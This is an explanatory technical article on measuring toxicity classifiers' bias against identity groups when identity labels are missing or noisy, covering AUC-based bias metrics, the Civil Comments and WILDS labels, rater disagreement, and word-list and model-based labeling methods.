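# Measuring a Text Classifier's Bias Against Identity Groups Without Reliable Identity Labels

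## What is measured and which labels are missing

A toxicity classifier is a model that scores how likely a text is to be toxic, abusive or hateful, usually from 0 to 1. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comment sections and social media. The operator of a site picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the software flags every comment that scores above it. Some sites delete flagged comments automatically, while others send them to a human moderator. Definitions of toxicity vary, but much of the research uses one from Jigsaw, a unit of Google's parent company Alphabet. Jigsaw's researchers counted a comment as toxic if it was "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion.

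These models make more mistakes on comments connected with some groups of people than with others. A classifier may flag a harmless remark about gay people but let through the same remark about dentists. To measure the difference, an auditor has to know which comments are connected with which group, and that information is usually missing, incomplete or wrong.

### How "gay" becomes a sign of toxicity

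In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had marked as toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave unreasonably high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man" because the word "gay" was overrepresented in the toxic training comments. It appeared in 3% of them but in only 0.5% of all comments, so a comment containing it was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. If roughly a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the held-out test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic. The link was weaker for "muslim", which appeared in 0.20% of toxic comments and 0.10% of all comments.

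People do use these words when they abuse gay people and Muslims, and the training data had too few harmless uses for the model to learn the difference. Dixon and colleagues tested this explanation by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, nearly all of them harmless, chosen to balance the overrepresented terms. This reduced the bias, while adding the same number of randomly chosen passages did not.

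Harmless sentences can get high toxicity scores from a model that nobody has corrected in this way. Vasserman's Jigsaw slides, *Conversation—AI*, list a score of 0.82 for an announcement that a gay and lesbian film festival starts today, and 0.46 for a plain definition of the word "Muslim". Commercial products have the same weakness. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five moderation services in 2024 and found that the services often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. In one test, they gave Google's service 200 toxic and 200 harmless texts about Jewish people. It flagged 385 of the 400, so at least 185 of the flagged texts were harmless.

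Much of this research audited a single classifier, Perspective API, which Jigsaw has offered free since 2017 and will shut down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that date, nobody will be able to rerun old audits on it. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied the tool and concluded that depending on it had harmed research: some researchers made claims the tool could not support, Jigsaw retrained it without notice, which made results from different years incomparable, and outsiders could measure its disparities but not trace their causes.

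### Two gaps and three scores

The simplest measurement starts from counts. Suppose a test set holds 200 comments that mention gay people and 10,000 that do not. Those 10,000 are the background, meaning all comments in the test set outside the group under study.

| | Comments mentioning gay people | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic comments | 150 | 9,200 |
| Non-toxic comments the classifier flags | 30 (20%) | 460 (5%) |
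| Toxic comments | 50 | 800 |
| Toxic comments the classifier misses | 10 (20%) | 200 (25%) |

The false-positive gap is the share of the group's non-toxic comments that the classifier flags, minus the same share for the background. Here it is 20% − 5% = 15 percentage points. The false-negative gap is the share of the group's toxic comments that the classifier misses, minus the same share for the background. Here it is 20% − 25% = −5 points. In this example the classifier is harsher on the group in both respects, flagging a larger share of both its non-toxic and its toxic comments. The raw share of comments flagged is a poor substitute for these gaps because it mixes the classifier's mistakes with differences in the comments themselves. It is 35% for the group and 10.6% for the background, but 25% of the group's comments are toxic, against 8% of the background's.

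Both gaps are measured at a single threshold, and they change, sometimes a lot, when it moves from 0.7 to 0.9. Researchers who want to describe the classifier independently of any particular threshold therefore use AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-toxic one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier always ranks the pair correctly, and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines three versions of AUC, which differ only in where the two comments come from.

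| Score | Toxic comment from | Non-toxic comment from | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | the group | the group | The classifier cannot tell toxic from harmless within the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | the background | the group | Harmless comments in the group outscore toxic ones elsewhere, so false positives are likely |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | the group | the background | Toxic comments in the group score below harmless ones elsewhere, so false negatives are likely |

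Because each metric compares randomly drawn pairs, it does not depend on how many toxic and harmless comments the group has. Borkan and colleagues tested the metrics on an early version of Perspective, using 77,000 artificial sentences built from templates and 50 identity words. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98 and the BNSP AUC 1.0, but the BPSN AUC was 0.43. The model separated toxic from harmless sentences about homosexual people almost perfectly, but more often than not it rated a harmless sentence about them as more toxic than a toxic sentence about somebody else. A later version, which Jigsaw had trained with extra harmless examples, had a BPSN AUC of 0.91.

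Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, interprets a low BPSN AUC alongside a high BNSP AUC as a sign that a classifier treats identity mentions as toxic. Surana trained an ordinary classifier on comments from news sites and found this pattern for comments mentioning white people, which had a BPSN AUC of 0.780 and a BNSP AUC of 0.948. The AUC over all comments was 0.940.

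The three AUCs can miss bias that a gap at a fixed threshold would reveal. If a classifier scores everything about a group slightly too high, but not high enough to overtake toxic comments elsewhere, the AUCs stay near 1. A site whose threshold falls inside that small shift will still flag harmless comments about the group but not about others. In Surana's experiments, giving rare groups more weight in training raised the BPSN AUC for mentions of white people from 0.780 to 0.884. At a threshold of 0.5, however, the difference in overall error rate between those comments and the background grew slightly, from 19.9 to 21.7 points, and 3.8% of the harmless ones now scored above 0.99, where none had before. The test set held only 276 comments mentioning white people, so that 3.8% is at most ten comments. Still, the result shows that the ranking can improve while a site that deletes the highest-scoring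 comments treats the group worse. An evaluation for a particular site should measure the gaps at that site's threshold and use the AUCs to describe the underlying model.

### Mentioned, attacked or writing

All of these measures require an identity label, a tag marking a comment as connected with a group. "Connected" can mean at least three things, and a label that captures one may be useless for another.

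An identity label for a comment can record whom the comment mentions, whom it attacks, or who wrote it, and these can differ. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) uses a test sentence made by masking the slur in a tweet: "straight creators stop putting the word [SLUR] in your edgy show/movie challenge 2020". The tweet mentions straight people by name and, through the slur, the people whom the slur insults. On most readings it attacks nobody, or at a stretch the straight creators it scolds. Its writer was a Twitter user whose profile listed non-binary pronouns. An auditor could therefore correctly file the comment under heterosexual people based on whom it mentions, under no group based on whom it attacks, or under gender-queer people based on who wrote it.

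Identity labels can record which groups a text mentions, which group it targets, or which groups its author belongs to. The Jigsaw research uses the first kind. Borkan and colleagues had raters record which genders, religions and other identities a comment refers to, and Vasserman's slides define the groups as those mentioned in the text, regardless of who wrote or received it. The TRuST dataset uses the second kind. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), annotators name the social group that a statement targets, ignore whom the speaker was addressing, and record no target if the victim is a single individual. For example, "Turkish people are useless" is labeled under ethnicity. The third kind records a fact about the author, and the text may give no hint of it.

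In *Multi-Dimensional Gender Bias Classification*, Dinan, Fan and colleagues (2020) draw a related distinction for gender, between the person spoken about, the person spoken to and the person speaking. They object to word lists because these merge the three roles. In "Hey, John, I'm Jane!", a list of names can identify a man and a woman, but not that the woman is speaking.

Which label an auditor needs depends on the harm in question. If the worry is that harmless discussion of Islam disappears from a site, the auditor needs to know which comments mention the identity. If the worry is that abuse of Muslims gets through, the auditor needs to know whom each comment attacks, since a false-negative gap based on mentions would also count comments that bring up Muslims while insulting another user. If the worry is that Muslims lose their own posts, the auditor needs to know each author's identity,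 because most of what people write says nothing about their religion. Measurements based on these different labels can disagree completely. For example, Hartmann and colleagues (2025) cite evidence that classifiers misread African-American English as offensive. A tweet in that dialect may not mention race, and a measurement based on mentions would then place it in the background group.

### Absent, partial and wrong labels

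In the worst case, no comment has an identity label. Dixon and colleagues say this is common for the identities of authors and readers, so they used the words of the text instead. The reasons are often legal. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods for coping with missing data, cites European data-protection law, which restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin or religious belief, and American rules that require lenders to treat applicants fairly without collecting their race or sex.

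More often, only part of a dataset has identity labels. Some labels are missing because people choose what to disclose. Wang and colleagues cite a figure of 14% for teenage users of Meta's platforms who share complete profiles. Others are missing because labelling costs money. Borkan and colleagues released 1.8 million news-site comments, but raters checked only about 450,000 for identity mentions, and the team had used models to select some of those because they were likely to contain one. The labelled part of a dataset is therefore seldom representative of the whole.

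Identity labels can also be present but wrong. Wrong labels need different remedies from missing ones, even though a missing label can be described as an extreme case of a noisy one. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) notes that methods designed for deliberately scrambled labels cover missing labels in principle, but the analysis of those methods does not apply to missing labels.

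Recall and precision measure a label's errors. Recall is the share of the group's comments that the label catches, and precision is the share of labelled comments that truly belong to the group. In the example of 200 comments about gay people, suppose that a word list tags 180 comments, of which 150 really are about gay people. Recall is then 150 out of 200, or 75%, and precision is 150 out of 180, or 83%. The list might miss a comment on "same-sex marriage", which Borkan and colleagues give as an example of a phrase that term matching can't catch, and might wrongly tag a comment about a man named Gay. The 50 missed comments are counted in the background and the 30 wrongly tagged ones in the group, so the measured gap can come out too small or too large.

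Researchers also use "recall" for the share of toxic text that the toxicity classifier catches, and "precision" for the share of the text it flags that is toxic. An audit should report recall for both the classifier and the identity label, because the classifier's can be high while the label's is low.

### The toxicity label underneath

Every gap also depends on a second label, whether a comment is toxic. Without it, a high flag rate proves little. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) reports that the word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the machine-written passages that Perspective scored above 0.5, against 0.7% of all passages. When one of the researchers read 50 random passages, 32% were false positives, 34% were toxic and 34% were unclear. This is a rough estimate from one reader and a small sample, but the unclear third suggests that no choice of metric will remove the ambiguity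 from this label.

Errors in the toxicity label can hide part or all of a gap. In the invented example, the classifier wrongly flagged 30 of 150 harmless comments about gay people. Suppose the raters had also wrongly marked 15 of those 30 as toxic. The measured false-positive rate for the group would fall to 15 out of 135, about 11%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 6, although the classifier's output had not changed. Hartmann and colleagues (2025) note that any comparison between groups assumes that the labels are valid and that the groups' comments are equally hard to judge. A group with more borderline comments will show higher error rates even if the classifier ignores identity.

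Raters from different identity groups also tend to label text differently. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) trained separate models on labels from LGBTQ raters, African-American raters and a control pool. Compared with the control model, the model trained on LGBTQ raters' labels had better BPSN scores for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better ones for "gay". The model trained on African-American raters' labels scored better than the control for "muslim" and worse for "gay" and "queer".

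When a post contains a slur that a community has reclaimed, annotators cannot settle its toxicity label without knowing the author's identity. Dorn and colleagues asked gender-queer annotators to judge each post twice, once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur refers to and once assuming the author did not. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, likewise relied on annotators who had been told to assume an in-group author. They compared the annotators' judgments on 300 posts with the output of eight language-model systems and Perspective, and found that no system reliably matched them. How many of those disagreements would be false positives on a real site depends on who actually wrote the posts, and author identity is the label that sites most often lack.

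## Using the identity labels people have already given

An auditor who needs to know which comments mention a group may be able to use a dataset that people have already labelled. The main public one is Civil Comments, a collection of news-site comments that Borkan and colleagues released. Researchers still use its identity columns to tell which groups each comment mentions, although those columns contain errors introduced at several stages.

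### How raters made the labels

Civil Comments was a commenting plug-in that ran on about 50 English-language news sites from 2015 to 2017. When it shut down, its owners left the comments in an open archive, and Jigsaw had people label them. The archive contains no user IDs, according to the dataset's page at TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. It therefore cannot be used to measure how a classifier treats comments written by members of a group.

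Raters judged the toxicity of all 1,804,875 comments in the main file. They also checked about 450,000 of these for identity mentions, answering one question per category, such as "What genders are mentioned in the comment?", and ticking every option that applied: male, female, transgender, other gender or no gender mentioned. Similar questions covered sexual orientation, religion, race or ethnicity, and disability, for 24 identities in all. Raters saw each comment without the one it replied to, so they could not have known that a reply such as "They should all go home" was about Muslims.

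Sources differ on how many people rated each comment for toxicity. Jigsaw's description of the data, reproduced in notebook.community's *Conversations Toxicity Detection*, gives up to ten raters, but thousands for some comments. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives three to ten, and *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes a version of this dataset, gives at least ten. Identity ratings were scarcer. In *Bias Discovery Within Human Raters*, Marchiori Manerba, Guidotti and colleagues (2022) counted 2,597,365 of them, by 4,592 raters, on 405,159 comments. The average was 6.4 per comment, and some comments had only four.

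The published label is the share of raters who ticked an identity. In one of Jigsaw's examples, "Why would you assume that the nurses in this story were women?" has a score of 0.8 for female and 0 for every other identity. Most users then convert the share into a yes or no, usually counting 0.5 or more as a mention.

### Jigsaw chose which comments to rate

Most comments mention no identity, so a random sample would have given raters very few about small groups. Jigsaw therefore started with a random sample of about 250,000 comments, according to Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, and added roughly 250,000 more that model predictions and word matching had marked as likely to mention an identity. These figures are rounded, since they add up to more than the number of comments that raters labelled, but they suggest that around half of the labelled comments were selected automatically.

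This makes it hard to say how often comments mention a group. In the main file, 10,997 comments mention gay or lesbian people, which is 2.7% of the rated comments and 0.6% of all comments. Preselection inflates the first figure, and the second leaves out any mentions in unrated comments. The true share is presumably in between.

Preselection can also distort the false-positive gap, even if raters label every comment correctly. Suppose 60% of harmless comments about gay people use an obvious word such as "gay", and the rest use phrases such as "two men raising a child". If the classifier wrongly flags 25% of the obvious comments and 5% of the others, its real false-positive rate for the group is 17%. If word matching raises the share of obvious comments to 90% in the test set, the measured rate is 23%.

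Preselection also changes the background. A word search for "black" picks up comments about black coffee, which count as background once raters correctly mark them as mentioning no identity group. If the classifier has learned to react to the same word, it will flag more of these than of ordinary comments, which raises the background rate and shrinks the gap. The published file doesn't record how each comment was chosen, so an auditor can't work out which of these effects is larger or undo them by giving the preselected comments less weight.

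### Half of the raters have to agree

Another of Jigsaw's examples begins "Continue to stand strong LGBT community". Of its raters, 80% said it mentions gay or lesbian people, 60% bisexual people and 30% transgender people. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the comment counts as mentioning gay, lesbian and bisexual people but not transgender people, even though the T in "LGBT" stands for transgender.

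*Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs* (Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani, 2022) gives a similar example. A commenter wrote that "the gay brings out the worst in some 'TradCaths' understanding of Christianity". Four of ten raters ticked homosexual, so the usual cutoff labels the comment as not mentioning sexual orientation. An audit then includes it in the background set, and if the classifier wrongly flags it because of the word "gay", the audit counts the mistake as a background error.

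The outcome also depends on the number of raters and how a researcher treats ties. If each rater independently has a 60% chance of noticing a particular mention, the comment's chances of getting the label are as follows.

| Raters | "At least half" must tick it | "More than half" must tick it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | 48% |
| 5 | 68% | 68% |
| 10 | 83% | 63% |

Two researchers who both say they used a majority vote can therefore get quite different groups from the same ratings. A 60% chance is not especially pessimistic, because raters who labelled identities in this dataset without help for *TIDE* (2023) agreed with each other only about 40% of the time.

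Votes can also split between related options. If four of ten raters tick "homosexual" for a comment about queer people, three tick "other sexual orientation" and three tick "other gender", then all ten have noticed the mention but no option reaches 0.5. Jigsaw has published the individual ratings, so an auditor can avoid this by counting the raters who ticked at least one of the related options.

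### Comments that nobody rated

About 1.4 million of the 1.8 million comments in the main file have no identity ratings. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* shows the first row of the training data. In that row, all 24 identity columns contain NaN (a missing value), and the column that counts the comment's identity raters contains zero.

These comments are easy to mistake for ones that mention no identity group. In Python, which most of these researchers use, testing whether a missing score (NaN) is at least 0.5 returns false without warning, as it would for a score of 0.

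This seems to have happened in Surana's study of toxicity classifiers, which describes 18,217 of its 20,000 test comments as background with "no identity mentioned". Comments that mention women make up 2.8% of that test set. In the main file, they make up 3.0% of all comments but 13.2% of those rated for identity, so the test set must consist largely of unrated comments. If it mirrors the main file, about 15,500 of the 18,217 background comments were never rated for identity.

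The effect on Surana's error gaps is probably small. Suppose that 5% of the background is really comments about women, and that the classifier wrongly flags 9% of harmless comments about women and 5% of other harmless comments. The background's false-positive rate would then be 5.2% instead of 5%. Any count of affected comments would be much further off. If 5% of the unrated comments in the main file mention women, that is 70,000 comments, more than the 53,429 that have the label.

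The same problem can affect a sample that researchers describe as neutral. For *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, a study of rater identity, a team at Google gathered 8,500 "identity-neutral" comments by excluding those labelled as mentioning African-American or LGBTQ people. Only 22% of comments had identity labels, so this rule could not exclude mentions in the rest. To find comments that did mention the two groups, the team used machine-learning models as well as the labels.

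### Mentions that the raters missed

Reyero Lobo and colleagues looked for identity mentions that the raters had missed. They used the Gender, Sex, and Sexual Orientation ontology, a structured vocabulary of 14,280 entries that includes more than 200 slang terms and links each entry to broader concepts. For example, a text containing "gay" also counts as containing "sexual orientation".

They sorted the rated comments by category, using the 0.5 cutoff, and drew 5,559 from each of six groups: gender, sexual orientation, religion, race, disability and no identity. Disability was the smallest category and determined the sample size. In these samples, 18,948 texts had no label for gender or sexual orientation. They then scored each text by its vocabulary. A term raised the score if it was more common in the gender and sexual-orientation samples than in the other four, and lowered it if it was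 less common.

They found 575 texts, or 3% of the 18,948, that contained terms related to gender or sexual orientation but that raters had not labelled that way. One comment reads "Its a mental order called gender dysphoria, and who is we?" Its raters linked it to mental illness, but none of the ten linked it to LGBT people, although gender dysphoria is distress that many transgender people experience. Another mocks "the Nazi pansies", and none of its four raters recognised "pansy" as a reference to gay men. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would not recover either comment, because no rater chose the relevant label.

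The 3% is a share of the texts *without* the label, so it doesn't mean that the labels are 97% accurate or that they miss 3% of the mentions. An auditor needs the label's recall, which can be low even if raters missed mentions in only a small share of a very large unlabeled pool. In the main file, 10,997 rated comments have the gay or lesbian label and about 394,000 don't. If 3% of the unlabeled comments really mentioned gay or lesbian people, raters would have missed about 11,800 comments, and recall would be 48% even if every existing label was right. If the figure was 0.3%, recall would be 90%.

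The 575 texts don't provide a basis for choosing between these figures, because the texts cover gender and sexual orientation together and come from an artificial pool in which disability, the rarest category, is as common as race. Raters may be especially likely to miss mentions of transgender people in comments about mental illness, so this pool could contain more misses than the dataset as a whole.

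The 575 comments are also not confirmed errors. The vocabulary score picked out "The Congressional Liberal Black Caucus is unfit to serve" because of the word "serve", which Reyero Lobo and colleagues present as a failure of their method. They treat "hon", in "Most liberals are white hon", as a slur against transgender people, but it could just as well be short for "honey". The list also includes a comment on abortion and gender selection that does not name any gender. Conversely, a comment that openly mentions "LGBTQ" and gender neutrality got a negative score because most of its words concern the media and government. The researchers think the real number of misses could be higher. They establish that raters miss mentions that depend on slang or specialist knowledge, but not how often.

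### What later work inherited

Many researchers get these labels through WILDS and never work with Jigsaw's original ratings. The WILDS team kept only comments with identity ratings, 448,000 in all, so its users cannot mistake an unrated comment for one that mentions no identity group. The team then converted each share of raters to a yes or no by majority vote and reduced the 24 identities to eight groups.

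| Category | Kept as a group | Merged into a larger group | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | male, female | transgender, other gender (into LGBTQ) | none |
| Sexual orientation | none | homosexual, bisexual, other (into LGBTQ) | heterosexual |
| Religion | Christian, Muslim | Jewish, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other (into "other religions") | none |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, White | none | Asian, Latino, other |
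| Disability | none | none | all four options |

The team merged groups to get large enough samples. Each of the eight groups has at least 500 toxic and 500 harmless comments in the test set, which Hindus, for example, would not have had as a separate group. The team dropped mental illness because it had too few examples, and noted that classifiers seemed to do better on it than on other groups.

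However, merging identities hides differences within the merged group. Borkan and colleagues found that Perspective's scores leaned most strongly towards toxicity for comments that mentioned black, gay and Jewish people. WILDS groups Jewish people with atheists and Buddhists, so a classifier that overrates the toxicity of comments about Jews could still do reasonably well on that group. Results for the LGBTQ group likewise mostly reflect how a classifier treats comments about gay people, because the main file has more than four times as many labelled comments about them as about transgender people.

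WILDS splits each of the eight groups into toxic and harmless comments and scores a classifier by its lowest accuracy on any of the resulting 16 sets. A standard classifier averaged 92.2% accuracy but reached only 56.0% on its worst set. Another classifier, trained to balance toxic and harmless comments, was 72.2% accurate on harmless comments that mention Black people and 92.6% accurate on those that mention Christians. These figures are useful for comparing classifiers, but they are not false-positive gaps, because WILDS does not report accuracy on a background set of comments that mention no identity group. An auditor who needs a background set has to build it from comments that raters checked for identity mentions and found none.

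Recent studies mostly use the labels without questioning them. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) and *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) test training methods on the 16 sets. So does *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), even though label noise is part of its subject. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) uses the 24 original columns instead, thresholds each at 0.5, and reports 44.0% accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people. Surana lists four limitations, including small groups and assigning each comment only to the first identity it mentions, but does not list errors in the identity labels. Even Marchiori Manerba and colleagues, who study how raters disagree about toxicity, use the combined identity labels unchanged and leave disagreement over identity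 to future work.

Wrong identity labels matter less for comparing two training methods, since both are evaluated with the same labels, than for claiming how badly a classifier treats a group. Borkan and colleagues wrote in 2019 that their metrics assume reliable labels, that this assumption does not always hold, and that they relied on having many raters per comment to limit the problem.

The meaning of a label can also change between studies. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) describes the identity columns as showing whether a comment *discloses* personal identity. Raters recorded only whether a comment mentioned an identity, and the commenter who asked about the nurses did not disclose one. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) compares 56 language models on 1,000 prompts that mention Black people and 1,000 that mention White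 people, and counts a model as fair if it calls equal shares of both toxic. But the two sets need not be equally toxic. In the WILDS test set, 31.5% of comments mentioning Black people are toxic, against 28.2% of those mentioning White people, so a model that made no mistakes there would fail this test by about three points.

*UNMASK* (2026) searches for patterns in the text that a classifier uses as shortcuts to a toxicity score, instead of starting from the eight groups. Six of the ten patterns it found in the WILDS data contain words for the eight identities, and a seventh concerns racism and sexism. The other three match nothing in the identity labels, so an audit based only on those labels would miss them.

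### Checks before using the column

The quickest check is the number of identity raters each comment had. Comments with none should be excluded from both the group and the background. The three Civil Comments files together should then contain 448,000 comments, and a much larger number means that unrated comments are still included.

An auditor should recompute the gap with different cutoffs, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and state whether a share exactly at the cutoff counts as a mention. If the gap is 15 points at one cutoff and 6 at another, the result depends heavily on borderline comments, and someone needs to read them. The auditor should also check whether the file holds shares or rounded values. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* counts any identity value above zero as a mention, which is correct for the rounded WILDS columns. Under the same rule, a comment in Jigsaw's original data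 would count as a mention even if only one rater in ten had marked the identity.

Civil Comments can also be used to test label consistency without collecting new ratings, because some comments have identical text but were rated separately. Jigsaw warns that their labels may differ. The share of these pairs that fall on opposite sides of the threshold shows how much a label depends on who rated the comment. Repeated comments are probably shorter and simpler than most, so labels across the full dataset may well be less consistent.

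An auditor can check the effect of preselection by comparing the rated and unrated comments on traits known for both, such as length, the share that raters found toxic and the share that the classifier flags. If the differences are large, the gap measured on the rated comments may not hold for the whole site.

None of these checks can find a mention that every rater missed. To find those, people who know the group and its slang have to read unlabelled comments. A plain random sample is inefficient, since if 0.3% of the unlabelled comments are misses, 500 of them will contain one or two. Readers should instead take many of the comments that one or two raters ticked or that contain terms from a specialist vocabulary, and a smaller random sample of everything else. The auditor should record how many comments came from each source, because those numbers are needed to estimate recall from the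 misses.

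## Labelling identity mentions with word lists and models

Software can label the comments that raters didn't. The cheapest method is a text search, which takes a few lines of code. The most expensive is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, which reads each comment and answers a written question about it. Every method misses some mentions and labels some comments wrongly, and spending more doesn't always reduce both kinds of error.

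### Word lists

Substring matching looks for a string of letters anywhere in a text. It finds "muslim" in "Muslims", but also "trans" in "transport" and "asian" in "Caucasian". Matching whole words avoids these false matches, but the list then needs to include the plurals and spelling variants that substring matching would catch. Whole-word matching still flags "black" in both "black people" and "black coffee", and it misses any mention whose words aren't on the list.

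The obvious remedy for missed mentions is a longer list. Dixon and colleagues used about 50 terms for their early work on Wikipedia comments. For *TIDE*, Emmanuel Klu and Sameer Sethi of Google Research built a list of 15,123. They started from United Nations population tables, a catalogue of religions and ethnic groups, Wikipedia's list of national adjectives, and glossaries from two LGBTQ organisations. Linguists and software then added grammatical variants, common misspellings and combinations such as "trans folks", which make up about two thirds of the entries. (The number of base terms is less certain, since the paper gives it as 1,277, 1,419 and 1,565 in different places.)

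The coverage is uneven, with 13,762 entries for race, nationality and ethnicity, 1,046 for gender and sexuality, and 355 for religion. Only 216 entries are marked as possible insults, which is few for a tool meant to find mentions in abusive text. Klu and Sethi also note that their terms don't cover associated words such as "temple", phrases such as "same-sex marriage", or stereotypes such as "kinky hair".

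They tested several ways of using the list on a quarter of the Civil Comments data that raters had checked for identity. Besides substring and whole-word matching, they tried reducing each word to its dictionary form and comparing it with the base terms only. They added filters to this, meant to separate "black" the colour from "black" the group. The filters analyse a sentence's grammar and keep an identity word if it describes a person, as in "black teacher", but drop it if it describes a thing. One filter recognised people from a list of nouns, and the other from how close a noun's meaning was to words like "person". Finally, they trained an entity recogniser, a small model that learns from labelled examples to mark particular kinds of words in a text.

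The table shows how often each method disagreed with the raters. "Wrong" counts labels the method gave and the raters didn't, and "missed" counts the reverse.

| Method | Race, nationality, ethnicity | Religion | Gender and sexuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 24,665 wrong, 10 missed | 424 wrong, 1,572 missed | 15,657 wrong, 34 missed |
| Whole words, all variants | 4,523 wrong, 27 missed | 206 wrong, 804 missed | 2,511 wrong, 125 missed |
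| Dictionary forms, base terms | 4,079 wrong, 32 missed | 197 wrong, 1,298 missed | 2,270 wrong, 103 missed |
| Same, with noun-list filter | 2,764 wrong, 586 missed | 164 wrong, 1,571 missed | 2,214 wrong, 240 missed |
| Same, with similarity filter | 3,309 wrong, 570 missed | 173 wrong, 1,126 missed | 2,456 wrong, 279 missed |
| Trained recogniser | 3,421 wrong, 38 missed | 193 wrong, 1,217 missed | 2,185 wrong, 131 missed |

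Klu and Sethi summarise each method with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low. The recogniser scored 91.92%, dictionary forms 91.13% and whole words 91.11%. Working backwards from the scores and counts gives an error rate of about 50% for substring labels and roughly 15% for whole-word labels.

On religion, the word list makes far more misses than wrong labels, the opposite of its errors on race. This is probably because raters who were asked which religions a comment mentions ticked "Christian" for comments about churches or the Pope, while the list covers only words for believers and their faiths.

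The filters worked less well than intended. In the race category, the noun-list filter removed 1,315 wrong labels but raised the number of misses from 32 to 586. Its rule explains the extra misses, because "marriage" is not a person and so the filter should drop "gay marriage" along with "black coffee". Klu and Sethi say these misses lowered the overall score, but their published counts suggest otherwise. Over all three categories, the noun-list filter removed 1,404 wrong labels and added 964 misses, and pooling the categories gives an F1 of about 91.4%, slightly higher than without it. (The same calculation reproduces the recogniser's published score almost exactly.) They may have averaged the categories differently. The difference is tiny, and an auditor should care more about which comments the filter loses, because a toxicity classifier may wrongly flag harmless arguments about gay marriage.

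### How much the 91% is worth

All of these scores treat the raters' labels as the truth, but raters miss mentions. All four raters overlooked the mention in a comment about "Nazi pansies", so a word-list match there would have counted as an error. Some of the labels counted as errors in the table are therefore correct, and the true precision of whole-word matching is probably higher than 85%.

The word list's true recall is probably lower than the table suggests, because Jigsaw's preselection left the test with too many comments containing obvious identity words. In an ordinary comment section, a larger share of the mentions would be indirect, so a word list would miss more of them.

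The three categories are also too broad for an audit. A method gets credit for putting a comment under religion whether the comment is about Muslims or Methodists. The gender and sexuality category includes "man" and "woman", and about five times as many comments in Civil Comments are labelled for women as for gay or lesbian people. A method could therefore do badly on comments about gay people and still score well on the category.

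The recogniser's lead of 0.8 points is the least informative of these figures, because it is a poor guide to what a recogniser could do with better training data. Klu and Sethi had noticed mistakes in the raters' labels, so they trained the recogniser only on comments where the whole-word matcher and the raters agreed. This kept many bad labels out of the training data, but it also kept out every mention that the matcher had missed. The recogniser could learn from context when "black" is a colour, and it made fewer wrong labels than the matcher, but it had no examples from which to learn that "same-sex marriage" refers to gay people.

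Klu and Sethi's second dataset was C4, a collection of web pages with no human identity labels, and they used the whole-word matcher's own output as the truth. The results show that the other methods resemble the matcher on new text, but not whether the matcher is right.

Klu and Sethi concluded that simple matching with a large list was the most practical choice. Recognisers for other kinds of text had a similar limit. *HebID* (2025), which labels 5,536 sentences from Israeli politicians' Facebook posts for twelve identities, describes earlier detectors as mostly restricted to explicit mentions and one label per text.

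### Showing the machine's labels to raters

People can also label identity mentions with help from software. Klu and Sethi chose 337 comments from Civil Comments to cover the three categories evenly and bring out the differences between their methods. They asked at least five raters per comment to mark the identity words. One group of raters saw only the comment, a second also saw suggestions from word matching alone, and a third also saw suggestions from word matching with disambiguation.

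They measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Unaided raters reached 0.40 and took 82.5 seconds per judgment. Raters who saw the word matcher's suggestions reached 0.76 and took 45.5 seconds. With disambiguated suggestions, agreement was 0.63.

Agreement between raters is useful evidence when they work independently, because independent raters seldom make the same mistake. Raters who all see the same software suggestion are no longer independent. Suppose the software wrongly marks "black" in "black market" as a racial term. If each of five raters has an 80% chance of accepting the suggestion, a majority will confirm the mistake 94% of the time. If each had a 10% chance of making the same mistake without the suggestion, a majority would do so less than 1% of the time.

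The study's check on accuracy is weak. Klu and Sethi compared the assisted labels with those of the unaided raters and got an F1 of 87.38% for word matching. But agreement among the unaided raters was only 0.40, so their labels are a poor standard, and no expert checked the 337 comments. The instructions also told raters not to mark words such as "church", "temple" and "mosque", so the raters used a narrower definition of a mention than an auditor may need.

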